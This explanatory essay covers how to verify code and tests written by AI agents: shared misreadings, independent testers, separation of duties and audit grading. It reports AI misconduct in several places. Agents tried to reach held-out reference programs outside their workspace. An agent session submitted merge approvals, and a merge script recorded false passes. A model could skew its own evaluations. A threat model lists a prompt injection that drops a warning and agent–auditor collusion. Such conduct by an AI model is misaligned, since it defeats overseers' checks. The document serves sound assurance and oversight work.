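The agent misread "tax on the total" and used the same misreading in both the script and the test. Adding more tests wouldn't help, because fifty partial refunds would all pass if their expected amounts came from that misreading. Sion and April (2026) point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that code and tests can match each other while both contradict the specification, even if nobody is trying to game the tests.

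A test can also take its expected result from the code it checks. An agent that has just written the refund script may run it, see 20p, and enter 20p as the expected amount. Programmers do this deliberately in *regression tests*, which check that a program still behaves as it did before. Such a test can catch a later change, but not a fault the program already had when the test was written.

Some checks compare a score with a pass mark, and the implementer may choose the mark after seeing the score. Suppose the developer runs the script on 1,000 past refunds and finds that 30 differ from the amounts the finance department calculated by hand. The developer decides that an error rate of 5% is acceptable, so the script passes, though it would have failed if a limit of 1% had been set in advance. If 60 had differed, the developer might have settled on 10%. When the developer sets the pass mark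 to fit the result, sound and faulty scripts pass alike, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Even an implementer who understands the requirement tests only the cases that come to mind. In one of Sion and April's experiments, an agent built a payment service in which each request carried a key, so that a user could retry it without paying twice. The agent correctly tied the key to the user, but never tested a retry from a new session. If a later change had tied the key to the session instead, all the agent's tests would still have passed, and a user who logged in again and retried might have paid twice.

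### What a pass is still worth

Suppose a sound result passes the tests 98% of the time and a faulty one passes 10% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.98 ÷ 0.10, or 9.8. Now suppose that 40% of faults come from a misreading shared by the work and its tests, and that these faults always pass, while the other 60% still pass 10% of the time. Faulty results then pass 46% of the time overall, and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.98 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.1.

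chance that a faulty result passes = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46

likelihood ratio of a pass = 0.98 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 2.1

If 10% of runs are faulty, a pass lowers the chance of a fault to about 5.0%, compared with 1.1% without the shared misreadings.

Better tests based on the same misreading would add little. Even if they caught every other kind of fault, faulty results would still pass 40% of the time, and the ratio would be only 2.45. Halving the share of faults that come from shared misreadings, from 40% to 20%, would raise the ratio to 3.5. The firm should therefore check that the implementer understood the requirement before it adds more tests.

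A failed test is much stronger evidence that a result is faulty than a pass is that it is sound. In the example, the test fails 54% of faulty results and 2% of sound ones, so a failure is 27 times as likely when the result is faulty.

Outsiders can also rerun the test, try it on a faulty script, or spot some errors just by reading it. The head of billing can see that "one of three 99p items returned, tax refund 20p" is wrong without reading any code. Until somebody checks the test, a sceptic should use a ratio closer to 2.1 than to 9.8, because the file contains no evidence that the script and its tests have different mistakes.

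### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Having someone else write the tests helps, but people who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed this when some of its 27 programs failed together. Engineers had hoped to make systems safer through *N-version programming*, which runs several independently written versions of a program side by side, assuming they will rarely fail together. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, Knight and Leveson concluded that this assumption does not hold.

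Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, developed the theory of such joint failures. Suppose 10% of cases are hard, and two people each get half of the hard cases and 1% of the easy ones wrong. Each is then wrong on 5.9% of all cases. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.35% of cases. The actual figure is about 2.5%, about seven times as high, even though the two never communicated.

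If one author writes a program and another writes its tests, the tester will be wrong on about 43% of the cases that the program gets wrong. That is much better than repeating every mistake, but much worse than the 5.9% expected if their mistakes were independent. Knight and Leveson studied programs rather than tests, but a test's author must also work out the right answers from the same specification. A clearer specification may help more than another author, because it makes the hard cases easier for everyone.

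### Models that test their own code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's faulty code affects the tests it writes afterwards. Each of five models attempted programming problems from three public collections, ten times per problem. For each problem that a model got wrong, the researchers kept the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests, unless it failed more than half of them. The model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty program or in a new one containing only the problem description.

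Tests written in the same conversation as the code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%. All five models did worse after writing the code. In related trials, showing the model the code and asking it to reason step by step or check its own tests did not close the gap. An auditor would not have noticed the problem from *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run, because average line coverage was above 95% in both conditions.

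If these tests never failed a correct program, a pass would have a ratio of about 1.16 in the first condition and 1.33 in the second. Both ratios are low partly because the researchers selected faults that were hard to find. But tests written in a new conversation missed three-quarters of the faults, so hiding the code from its author removes only part of the overlap.

Sion and April found a larger benefit from a new session. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services and write tests for them, then compared those tests with tests written in separate sessions. They measured the tests with 46 *seeded faults*, small errors placed in correct versions of the services. Every seeded version passed a basic test suite but failed a fuller, hidden one. The ratios below are calculated from their detection rates, assuming no false alarms, and apply only to faults like the seeded ones.

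| Who wrote the tests, and from what | Seeded faults caught | Highest likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The session that built the service | 85.1% | 6.7 |
| A fresh session, from the specification | 90.6% | 11 |
| A fresh session, from the specification and code together | 93.7% | 16 |
| A fresh session, from the specification first and then the code | 95.4% | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification first and then the code | 85.1% | 6.7 |

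Sion and April registered their main comparison, between the first and fourth rows, before running it. The fourth row's tests did better on 11 faults, the builder's did better on one, and the two tied on 34. They did equally well on the equipment loans service. Using another company's model didn't improve the results, but that may be because GPT-5.5 was a weaker tester.

Reading the code helped here but hurt in Konstantinou and colleagues' study, probably because they used only faulty programs, while Sonnet's services were correct in all 15 runs. A tester who copied the services' behaviour therefore copied the right answers. An auditor doesn't know in advance whether the code is correct, so the safest order is to write tests from the specification, freeze them, and only then read the code and add more. Because the services were correct, Sion and April could not measure shared misreadings.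 Their builder's tests missed faults because they left cases out.

How much the tester knows about the requirement can matter more than the number of tests. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), Claude models wrote small functions from short requests that left out some rules, such as how to handle invalid input. Another Claude model wrote the tests. It was given either the request alone, with an instruction to try unusual cases, or the request and a full list of the rules. After one or two rounds of repairs based on those tests, the code was correct 38 percentage points more often when the tester had the rules. Doubling the number of tests barely helped. In a separate comparison, tests based on a plain paragraph of rules caught 27 of 30 faults, while tests based on a plan without the rules caught two. The list made no difference on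 algorithmic problems that the request already specified well.

Tests written without the rules also failed 33% of correct programs, while tests written with them failed none. In six further tasks based on published standards, tests written without the rules caught only 32% of faulty programs. These two rates come from different tasks, but tests with both rates would pass 67% of correct programs and 68% of faulty ones, so a pass would not help distinguish correct programs from faulty ones. Wrong expected answers are common in model-written tests. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) found that, on average, only 60% to 73% of individual test cases were correct across several models and benchmarks.

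*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) provides the best evidence on longer work by agents. It tested agents on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. The agents could run, test and revise their code before submitting it. Of about 926 submissions, 249 (27%) were wrong.

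Language models then classified the weaknesses in the agents' own checks on those 249 submissions, and could give each submission more than one label. In 73.1% of cases, the tests covered too few situations, and in 70.3% they relied on generic consistency checks, which a wrong program can also pass. In 28.5%, the tests shared an error with the code. These percentages are approximate, because the three judging models gave identical labels in only 104 of the 249 cases and a fourth model settled the rest.

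In the worked example, shared misreadings account for 87% of the faulty results that pass (0.40 ÷ 0.46), so the example may overstate their importance relative to missing cases. However, Hamdi and colleagues gave their agents detailed specifications, which leave less room for misreading than a one-line request about refunds.

Writing good code and writing good tests also seem to be partly separate skills. When the models had one attempt and couldn't run anything, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code most often, 87.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on code and 82.6% on tests. A firm choosing a model to write tests therefore shouldn't assume its best coding model is the best choice.

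### Misleading passes in practice

On 1 October, while Bashi AI had GitHub's enforcement of its merge rule switched off, the only remaining check was a script that was meant to merge changes only after their tests had passed. The script recorded four merges as passing. Manji later found that three of the changes had failed a completed test run before they were merged, and that the fourth was merged before any test run had started. After a failed job was restarted, the script had read the pull request's combined status instead of the result of the required test on the exact version. The firm's change log repeated the false result.

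The agent session that ran the merges also ran the script that checked them, though Manji doesn't say who wrote the script. The four changes may still have been sound, since the failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main version of the code that day. But the word "passed" in the log was no longer evidence, because it didn't separate changes that had passed from ones that hadn't. GitHub's records exposed the error, and the team changed the script to read the required test's result directly.

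Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe several misleading checks on a software platform for a healthcare practice. Coding agents built the platform under the direction of a woman with no formal training in software engineering. She could try a new page herself but had to rely on automated checks for things she couldn't see, such as backups.

Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. Another report's pass rate included only checks that returned a result. If 88 of 100 checks had passed, 2 had failed, and 10 had returned nothing, for example, that method would have given 98% instead of 88%. In the most damaging incident, a monitor wrongly classified long-running work as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the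 practice's operations.

She responded by having the targeted failures deliberately recreated and confirming that the matching checks failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she explained. Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with four security references that nobody had consulted when building the checks, and found that they covered 69 of 84 relevant items. The comparison is useful because the items came from outside the project, but it can't establish that each check works. The study covers one project, and the agents that built and reviewed its code all used Claude models.

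Evaluations of AI models can have a similar overlap. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that staff had used the model extensively "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the system that measures it, and warned that teams under pressure may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

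Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6, because it thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of this kind and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second reason is weaker if Anthropic relied on evaluations the model had helped to debug. Even without a misaligned goal, the model could cause a false score by making an honest mistake while repairing a grader. Anthropic does not say in the passage that the model wrote the evaluations, and it does not identify the ones the model worked on, so an outsider cannot tell which results to discount.

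### Repairing the evidence

**The implementer can file the tests and pass mark before the work starts**, with a hash that someone else keeps. This prevents anyone from copying expected answers from the finished script or changing the pass mark to suit the result. If a test later turns out to be wrong, the firm can correct it openly and keep both versions. Filing tests early doesn't correct a misreading, though, so the agent could have written its 20p test before the script and still been wrong.

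An auditor can seed copies of the script with known errors and count how many the tests catch. If they catch 18 of 20, about 10% of scripts with similar errors would pass. Twenty is a small sample, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

Someone other than the implementer should choose the faults used to test the verifier, and easy faults make it look more effective than it is. In Sion and April's study, the implementer's own tests caught about 95% of simple automatic changes to the code but only 85.1% of the seeded faults.

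Seeding the script with errors can also miss a misreading shared by the script and its test. If the auditor changes the tax rate in the refund script from 20% to 25%, the agent's test will fail, so the test will look effective even though its expected answer is wrong. The auditor should also run the test on a script known to follow the finance department's rule. That script refunds 19p, and when the test rejects it, the auditor can see that the test is wrong.

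**Another party can write held-out cases**, which are tests based on the requirement and never shown to the implementer. The finance department could work out a few partial refunds by hand. If its cases caught three-quarters of the shared misreadings in the worked example and nothing else, faulty results would pass 16% of the time instead of 46%. The ratio would rise from 2.1 to about 6.1, provided the new cases never failed a sound script.

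Writing test cases from the requirement can also reveal ambiguities. Sion and April deliberately left five questions open in one specification. The Claude sessions that first wrote tests from the specification raised some of these questions in most runs, while the session that built the service never did. Someone in the finance department who had to write down the correct refund for a 99p item would probably notice that "total" could mean two things.

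The agent must not be able to reach the held-out cases. In Hamdi and colleagues' early runs, some agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, so the researchers isolated the agents. For a failed case, Sion and April recommend giving the builder the input and the faulty behaviour but not the test's code. The builder can then fix the fault, but it has seen that case, so the auditor needs new cases for the next version.

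Hamdi and colleagues also tried separate coding and testing agents. The tester could run the program but not read its source code, and only the tester could approve a submission. Averaged across tasks, the estimated chance of three correct submissions in a row was 88.8%, compared with 78.8% for the best agent working alone. Part of the gain may have come from the models, because the pair used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the study didn't test either one as an agent working alone. If one developer controls both agents, they are still one party. Sion and April therefore recommend that the builder's orchestrator be unable to start, configure or stop the verifying agent.

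A separate tester can also make mistakes. In Sion and April's study, tests from the best-performing condition initially blocked correct services in 14 of 15 runs. Most of the false failures occurred because the researchers' own software ran some tests without their inputs, which they discovered after a building agent objected. With that error corrected, the tests still blocked eight correct services. A person should therefore settle disputed failures by checking the requirement. Passing an outside test suite doesn't guarantee that code is correct either. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) ran open-source projects' own tests on model-written changes, inspected 212 commits by hand, and found incorrect code that had passed.

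Another party can rerun the same tests on the same version, using its own computer. This would have exposed the false passes at Bashi AI. It can also catch a pass that came from luck. One of Bashi's engineers found a test that failed three of five runs on a local machine after passing on the shared server. A test that fails 60% of the time has a 40% chance of passing a single run, but only about a 1% chance of passing five in a row. Rerunning can't correct a wrong expected answer. The agent's refund test, for example, will accept 20p on every computer.

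These repairs take time, so a firm may reasonably reserve the most time-consuming ones for its riskiest work. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, assigns each program a level according to how serious its failure could be. It requires independence for some verification objectives, and for more of them at higher levels. Sion and April suggest the same approach for agents' code, with strict fault seeding for access controls and a few example tests for a formatting tool. The billing firm could accept the agent's own tests for invoice layout but require the finance department's held-out cases for any change to the tax.

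## Comparing all the role combinations

The table below covers all six pairs of the four roles, along with the implementer who writes the verifier and the party that holds every role. The row for each pair assumes that other parties hold the remaining roles. To *re-perform* a check is to repeat it from the original inputs instead of reading the report of it.

| Combination | What is lost | What survives | Cheapest repair |
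|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and implementer | The chance that a separate operator notices faults during the run | Outside reviews, approvals and tests | Another party reviews the result |
| Operator and reviewer | An independent second observation | Faults that the operator admits, and tests that others can rerun | Another party re-performs a few checks from the original request |
| Operator and approver | A second decision | The reviewer's findings | Another party accepts the exact version before it takes effect |
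| Implementer and reviewer | An independent look at the implementer's own code | An informed check of how the operator used it | Whoever set the requirement works out a few results by hand |
| Implementer and approver | An impartial decision about faults in the code | The reviewer's findings, and a second decision about the operator's work | Whoever set the requirement settles disputed findings |
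| Reviewer and approver | A check on the review | One informed, independent decision | Another party re-performs a sample of the reviews |
| Implementer writes the verifier | Assurance that the test doesn't repeat the implementer's misreading | A test that outsiders can rerun and try on known faults | Whoever set the requirement adds held-out cases |
| One party holds every role | Every independent observation and decision | The result itself, the tests and any admitted faults | One other party both reviews and approves |

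### One party builds and runs

The coding agent in the refund run both built and ran the system. Combining these roles loses a little evidence, because someone who runs a system they didn't build may notice it misbehaving. If a separate operator noticed and corrected a fifth of the faults, 80 of 1,000 runs would reach the reviewer with a fault, instead of 100. If the reviewer catches 90% of faults, the chance of a fault after a clean report would then be about 0.9%, compared with 1.1% when one party does both. The reviewer's report has a likelihood ratio of 10 in both cases, because she examines the finished script and her check doesn't depend on whether one party or two produced it.

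The same pair can do more harm in an evaluation. A team that builds a test environment and also runs a model in it can adjust the environment after a poor score, try again, and report only the better result. Suppose a safe model always passes and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time by luck. A pass on a single attempt is then 5 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the team allows itself five attempts, an unsafe model passes at least once about 67% of the time, and the ratio falls from 5 to 1.5. The team can avoid most of this problem by fixing the environment's version in advance and sending a record of every attempt to someone outside the team.

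### One party reviews and approves

Many software teams combine these roles on purpose. The second developer reads the change, and her approval releases it. She is better informed than a head of billing who reads only a summary. But if she approves every run she finds no fault in, her approval follows automatically from her report, so the combined ratio stays at 10.

Nobody checks her review. If she rushes one review in five and passes every run she rushes, faulty runs get a clean report 28% of the time (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1), and the ratio falls to about 3.6. A separate approver who spotted half of the rushed reviews and made her redo them properly would raise the ratio to 5.3. The approver wouldn't have to read code, but would have to notice that her notes never mention partial refunds.

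A reviewer who also decides on the release may call a fault minor to avoid having to hold up the release herself. She can reduce this pressure by filing her findings before she decides, and another party can re-perform one review in ten, chosen at random.

A developer who holds every role therefore needs only one other person to fix the record. If a second developer takes over both review and approval, the record gains an independent observation and an independent decision. The first developer keeps building and running, the two roles that usually weaken the evidence least when combined. Handing over only approval would help much less, because the second developer might then rely on the first developer's self-review.

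### The implementer checks someone else's run

Suppose the second developer wrote the refund script, a finance clerk has an agent run it on March's returns, and the developer reviews that run. She will probably notice if the clerk loaded February's prices, but she is much less likely to notice that her script refunds 20p of tax instead of 19p, because she will check it against the same reading of the rule she used to write it.

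If she catches 90% of the clerk's mistakes but only 10% of the faults in her script, her clean report has a ratio of 10 for the clerk's work and 1.1 for the script. If the two kinds of fault are equally common, she catches half of all faults and the overall ratio is 2, which understates the evidence about the clerk's work and overstates the evidence about the script. So her report should give separate findings on how the clerk ran the script and on whether the script is correct. The finance department can provide better evidence about the script by calculating a few refunds by hand.

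Now suppose another developer reviews the March run and the script's own developer approves it. Her approval is a real second decision about the clerk's work. But if the reviewer reports the extra penny, she can reply that the script is meant to work that way, and others may believe her because she knows the script best. The finding stays in the file, so an auditor can still see the dispute. The finance department should resolve it, since it set the rule.

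This pair rarely occurs alone in an ordinary code change. The implementer is usually the operator too, so an implementer who approves the change also approves their own run.

### A reviewer who fixes the fault

A reviewer who finds the 20p refund may correct the line herself. Her finding is still good evidence that version 7 of the script was faulty. But the correction makes her an implementer of version 8, so when she says version 8 is correct, she is reviewing her own work. LeadDev's figures for agent pull requests suggest that this is common.

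As a reviewer in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 broke more of Claude Opus 4.7's programs than it fixed. A fault in the refund fix could be just as easy to miss. Suppose the new line always compares the original invoice with the same invoice minus one item. It correctly refunds 19p in tax for the first of the three 99p items, but also 19p for each of the other two. A customer who returns all three separately gets back 57p of the 59p they paid in tax.

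Somebody else therefore has to review the fix. The developer who ran the agents can do it because they didn't write it. They may still misread the rule in the way that caused the original fault, so they should check the fix against refunds that the finance department has calculated, including a case with several returns from one invoice.

The reviewer can stay independent by reporting the failing refund and leaving the correction to the developer, though this takes another round of review. If she pastes in replacement code for the developer to accept, she is no longer independent, because she wrote the code.

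If the fault is urgent, she can stop the script without rewriting it. Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement in AAM/5C, a model for companies that let agents run much of their computing. A *policy auditor* can tighten the rules on agents immediately, for instance by lowering a limit, but a different person drafts the lasting change. Goujon reasons that refusing an action by default creates no new security risk. Refusals can still cause problems, such as late refunds, so the firm shouldn't leave the script off for long.

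### Rules that forbid pairs

Clark and Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), which the US standards agency NIST included in a workshop report on integrity, gives an early rule of this kind. In their model, people can change important data, such as a ledger, only through certified programs, and whoever certifies a program may not execute it. For the refund script, this means the person who accepts the script can't also be the clerk who runs it.

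According to *The Clark-Wilson Model*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, each permission specifies a user, a program and the data that the user may change with it. For example, a permission might let the finance clerk run version 7 of the refund script on the March invoices. The system must also authenticate the user and log each use. An agent that writes a new script and runs it on live invoices before anyone certifies it would break these rules. But certifying a script doesn't ensure that the clerk runs it with the right month's prices, so it can't replace a review of the run.

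Nash and Poland showed that a system can fail Clark and Wilson's rules and still separate duties sensibly. Their example was a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions, which had a well-defined policy that included separation of duty. An auditor who finds a breach of such a rule should therefore look for other controls before concluding that the record is weak.

AAM/5C instead forbids the same person from both writing and auditing the policies for one area of work, although they may hold the two roles in separate areas if they declare it. Goujon argues that without this ban, one person would write a rule, check that agents follow it, and test whether that check works. The ban resembles one on combining the implementer and reviewer roles.

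But the policy auditor also co-signs new policies, and so later audits policies they approved. To limit this risk under the model, the person who sets the agents' objectives must also sign, and internal audit checks the policies the auditor co-signed. Goujon presents the model as a proposal and reports no measurements of how well it works.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software vendor SuperAgentX AI that limits particular actions. The system allows an agent's request, denies it, or pauses the agent until a person in a named role approves. In the paper's banking example, an agent can put a temporary hold on a suspicious transaction but needs a fraud officer's approval to block the account. In another, an agent at a gas terminal can stop a transfer after a confirmed leak, but only a control-room supervisor can approve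 a restart. As in AAM/5C, restarting something requires a different party from the one that stopped it.

Neither example requires the approver to be different from whoever instructed the agent, so a fraud officer could tell the agent to block an account and then approve the agent's request. The prototype made the right decision in all nine test cases, but the approval tests checked only that it asked for approval, not who gave it. A firm that uses such a system should also require the approver and whoever instructed the agent to have different controllers.

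### One grade for a whole audit

Rules about pairs of roles can establish that a reviewer is a separate party, but not how independent their review is. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the audited system, and how well the evidence resists tampering. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

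The components scale ranks the kinds of AI reviewer compared earlier, from 0 for the same model and tools to 2 for another vendor's. A grade of 3 requires that the auditor share no model with the audited system and have a separate route to the data. If either side won't disclose its components, the grade can't exceed 1. A simple rule-based checker has no model to share, but it may read the same incomplete data as the agent. Its author may also have misunderstood the requirement in the same way as whoever configured the agent, and a list of software components wouldn't reveal that.

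Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest grade because one weak point is enough to get an undeserved clean report. An auditor under the firm's control may sign anything, an auditor using the same model may miss the same faults, and altered records can support any account of the run. The self-review in the refund run therefore gets 0. The grade covers only the auditor's position, so an audit can still get a high grade when the run's operator also approved the run.

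Their model of the invoice-checking agent has four kinds of fault, including the rewritten log mentioned earlier:

- An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent drop a warning.
- Someone submits a duplicate invoice with altered payee details.
- An operator rewrites the agent's log.
- The agent and the auditor's agent secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

For each kind of fault that the agent missed, the model calculates

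chance that the audit reports it = chance that the auditor reports what it catches × catch rate × (1 if the records can reveal the fault, otherwise 0)

For an internal team that uses an agent from the same model family, this gives the 5.9% calculated earlier. With only the provider's logs, the team could see only the first two kinds of fault, so it would have no chance of reporting the other two. The table gives each audit's result for the kind of fault it handles worst. The last column is calculated from those percentages, assuming the auditors raise no false alarms.

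| Audit | Control, components, evidence | Overall grade | Faults reported, worst kind | Likelihood ratio of a clean report for that kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 1.1 |
| Regulator's auditor, different components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
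| Internal team, different components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 2.1 |
| External firm, another vendor's model, witnessed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 1.8 |
| External firm, different components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 4.4 |

In this model, an internal team with different components and attested records does almost six times as well as an external firm that uses a model from the same family as the audited system. A company may therefore get little for its money if it hires an outside auditor without asking which model the auditor uses.

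Like the catch rates, these percentages come from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of real audits. When they varied the two values behind the 5.9%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. If the internal team's rule-based check doesn't help with the fault, the team's 51.6% drops to 30.6%, still well above 8.9%. The model also leaves out faults that human auditors would find through their own checks, so it may underrate a diligent internal team.

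### How well the lowest grade works

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested their rule on all 64 possible combinations of grades. They compared it with other ways of combining the three grades, using the model's worst-case results as the standard. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a rule put the audits in the same order as the model's results. A rule overstates an audit if its score is higher than the model's result, with both on a scale from 0 to 1.

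| Rule | Rank correlation with the worst case | Overstates | Understates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | 0.69 | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Average of the three | 0.68 | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Product of the three | 0.71 | 15.6% | 34.4% |

Averaging the grades overstates so often because high grades on two scales can offset a low grade on the third. The regulator's auditor who has only the provider's logs averages 2.3 out of 3, yet has no chance of reporting two of the four kinds of fault. Multiplying the grades predicts the worst case slightly better than taking the lowest grade and overstates less often, but it understates more.

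Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that seldom overstating is not enough to recommend a rule, since a rule that gave zero to every audit except a perfect one would never overstate. They keep the lowest-grade rule partly because it is easy to read and shows which scale is weakest, which a product doesn't do.

Some audits do better than audits with a higher overall grade. The internal team with different components has an overall grade of 1 and reports 51.6% of faults in its worst case, while the external firm with 2 on every scale reports 45.8%. Across the 1,158 pairs of combinations with different overall grades, the higher-graded audit did better in 70.5%, equally well in 24.2% and worse in 5.4%. These reversals occur because nobody has calibrated the scales against one another, so a 2 for control may be worth much less than a 2 for components.

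The comparison also depends on the assumption that an operator's review of its own run contributes nothing. When Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that operators report 20% of the faults they catch, the number of pairs in the wrong order rose from 62 to 134. The average then ranked the audits better than the lowest grade did, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.58. Operators do sometimes report their own faults, so this seriously weakens the case for using the lowest grade.

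An auditor should therefore publish all three grades, as the protocol requires, and not rely on the lowest one to rank audits. The lowest grade also may not identify the best repair. In the model, an audit with 1 on every scale has a worst case of 0%, because the provider's logs can't reveal two of the four kinds of fault. Raising either control or components to 3 leaves the worst case at 0%, but raising evidence to 2 lifts it to 17.4%. If the model is roughly right, a firm in that position should arrange for an outside witness to hold hashes of its logs before it pays for an outside auditor.

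## Forbidding a combination or disclosing it

The billing firm can forbid developers from controlling the review of their own runs, so that no script goes live until another party has reviewed it. Or it can allow developers to hold both roles, provided they declare this in the record.

### What each rule does for the reader

A ban is easy to check, because an auditor with a role table only has to compare two names. With a ban, a customer who reads the record later doesn't need to know how many faults self-reviews miss. A ban also removes the incentive to find nothing, which disclosure leaves in place. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* gives the example of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to a more compliant competitor.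 Disclosing who had paid for each rating would not have changed that.

Bans on combining roles are hardest for small teams to follow. Goujon responds to the objection that his AAM/5C model has too many roles for a mid-sized organisation by saying that two full-time posts could cover all five human roles in a system of 500 components, at an assumed cost of €270,000 a year. But in any one area, one person must set the objectives, another must write the policies and a third must audit them, however small the organisation. They can work part-time, but they must be three different people. Goujon lets smaller organisations use their existing internal control staff as auditors. The model forbids people from combining roles if they would then check their own work, but only requires them to declare the combination if the roles are in separate areas.

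A team that can't keep two roles separate may comply in name only with a ban on combining them. Bashi AI required approval from a second account, but 71 of its merges relied on approvals submitted by an agent session. An outsider would have learned more from a note disclosing that nobody had recorded whether a person made those decisions. Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, similarly warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law.

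When a small team discloses that it has combined roles, outsiders can still use its record because they know how much to discount it. In the earlier example, a customer who mistakes the developer's self-review for an independent review will estimate a 1.1% chance of a fault. An honest declaration lets the customer correct this to 9.1%, the figure for a reviewer with the same model and tools.

That is a large correction, but the declaration leaves the chance of a fault unchanged at 9.1%. It tells the customer how little the review proves, but not whether the refund is right. Only a new observation, such as a refund that the finance department calculates by hand, can provide the evidence that the self-review didn't.

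### How accountants draw the line

In the US, whether an accountant may lack independence from a client depends on what the accountant's report claims. In a *compilation*, an accountant arranges a client's figures into financial statements and gives no assurance that they are right. The accounting and review standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants let an accountant who isn't independent do a compilation, as long as the report discloses the lack of independence. The accountant can leave out the reasons, but if they give one they must give them all, so that they can't mention a harmless tie and omit a serious one.

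A *review* gives limited assurance about the statements, and an audit gives an opinion on them. An accountant who isn't independent may issue neither, even with full disclosure. Because a compilation offers no independent judgement, its reader loses little when the accountant has a conflict, whereas the reader of an audit would lose the independent judgement the client paid for.

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, requires auditors with impaired independence to decline the work if they can. Disclosure is a fallback for auditors who can't decline because a law assigns the work to them. They must disclose the impairment and modify the usual statement that they followed the standards, so they no longer claim to have followed them fully.

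The same division supports the earlier advice to file a self-review with the operator's work. Filing it under "review" would imply an independence that the evidence can't support.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines both approaches too. Its strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Goujon points out that a system of agents isn't high-risk just because it acts autonomously. It can be high-risk if, for example, it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure. A July 2026 amendment clarified that a system doesn't have a safety function if it only assists users, automates work or makes a service more efficient. The refund agent would almost certainly fall outside the high-risk rules.

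For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education and credit scoring, Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems. The provider examines its own quality management and technical documentation, then declares that the system conforms, without needing an outside party to agree.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. A provider can assess its own system only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity. AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in those laws, which often also involves a notified body. The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, so Scholl's objection to the rating agencies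 applies here to some extent.

Article 14 also prohibits anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. According to the Act's recitals, the person operating the system can be one of the two, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. An auditor would still want to know whether the second person looked at the images or only at the first person's answer.

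### Whether readers discount enough

A declaration can fail if readers discount the evidence too little, or if the people who make it feel free to behave worse afterwards. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found both problems in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers paid for high estimates inflated their advice more when participants were told about the pay. Participants discounted the advice somewhat, but by less than the extra inflation, so disclosure left them worse off.

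*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports similar effects in later experiments by the same researchers. Advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and they seemed to feel morally free to do so because they had warned people. Readers discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice beside it.

Other experiments had more mixed results. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) put their result in the title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) is more encouraging. When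 advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, many avoided one because they would have had to disclose it.

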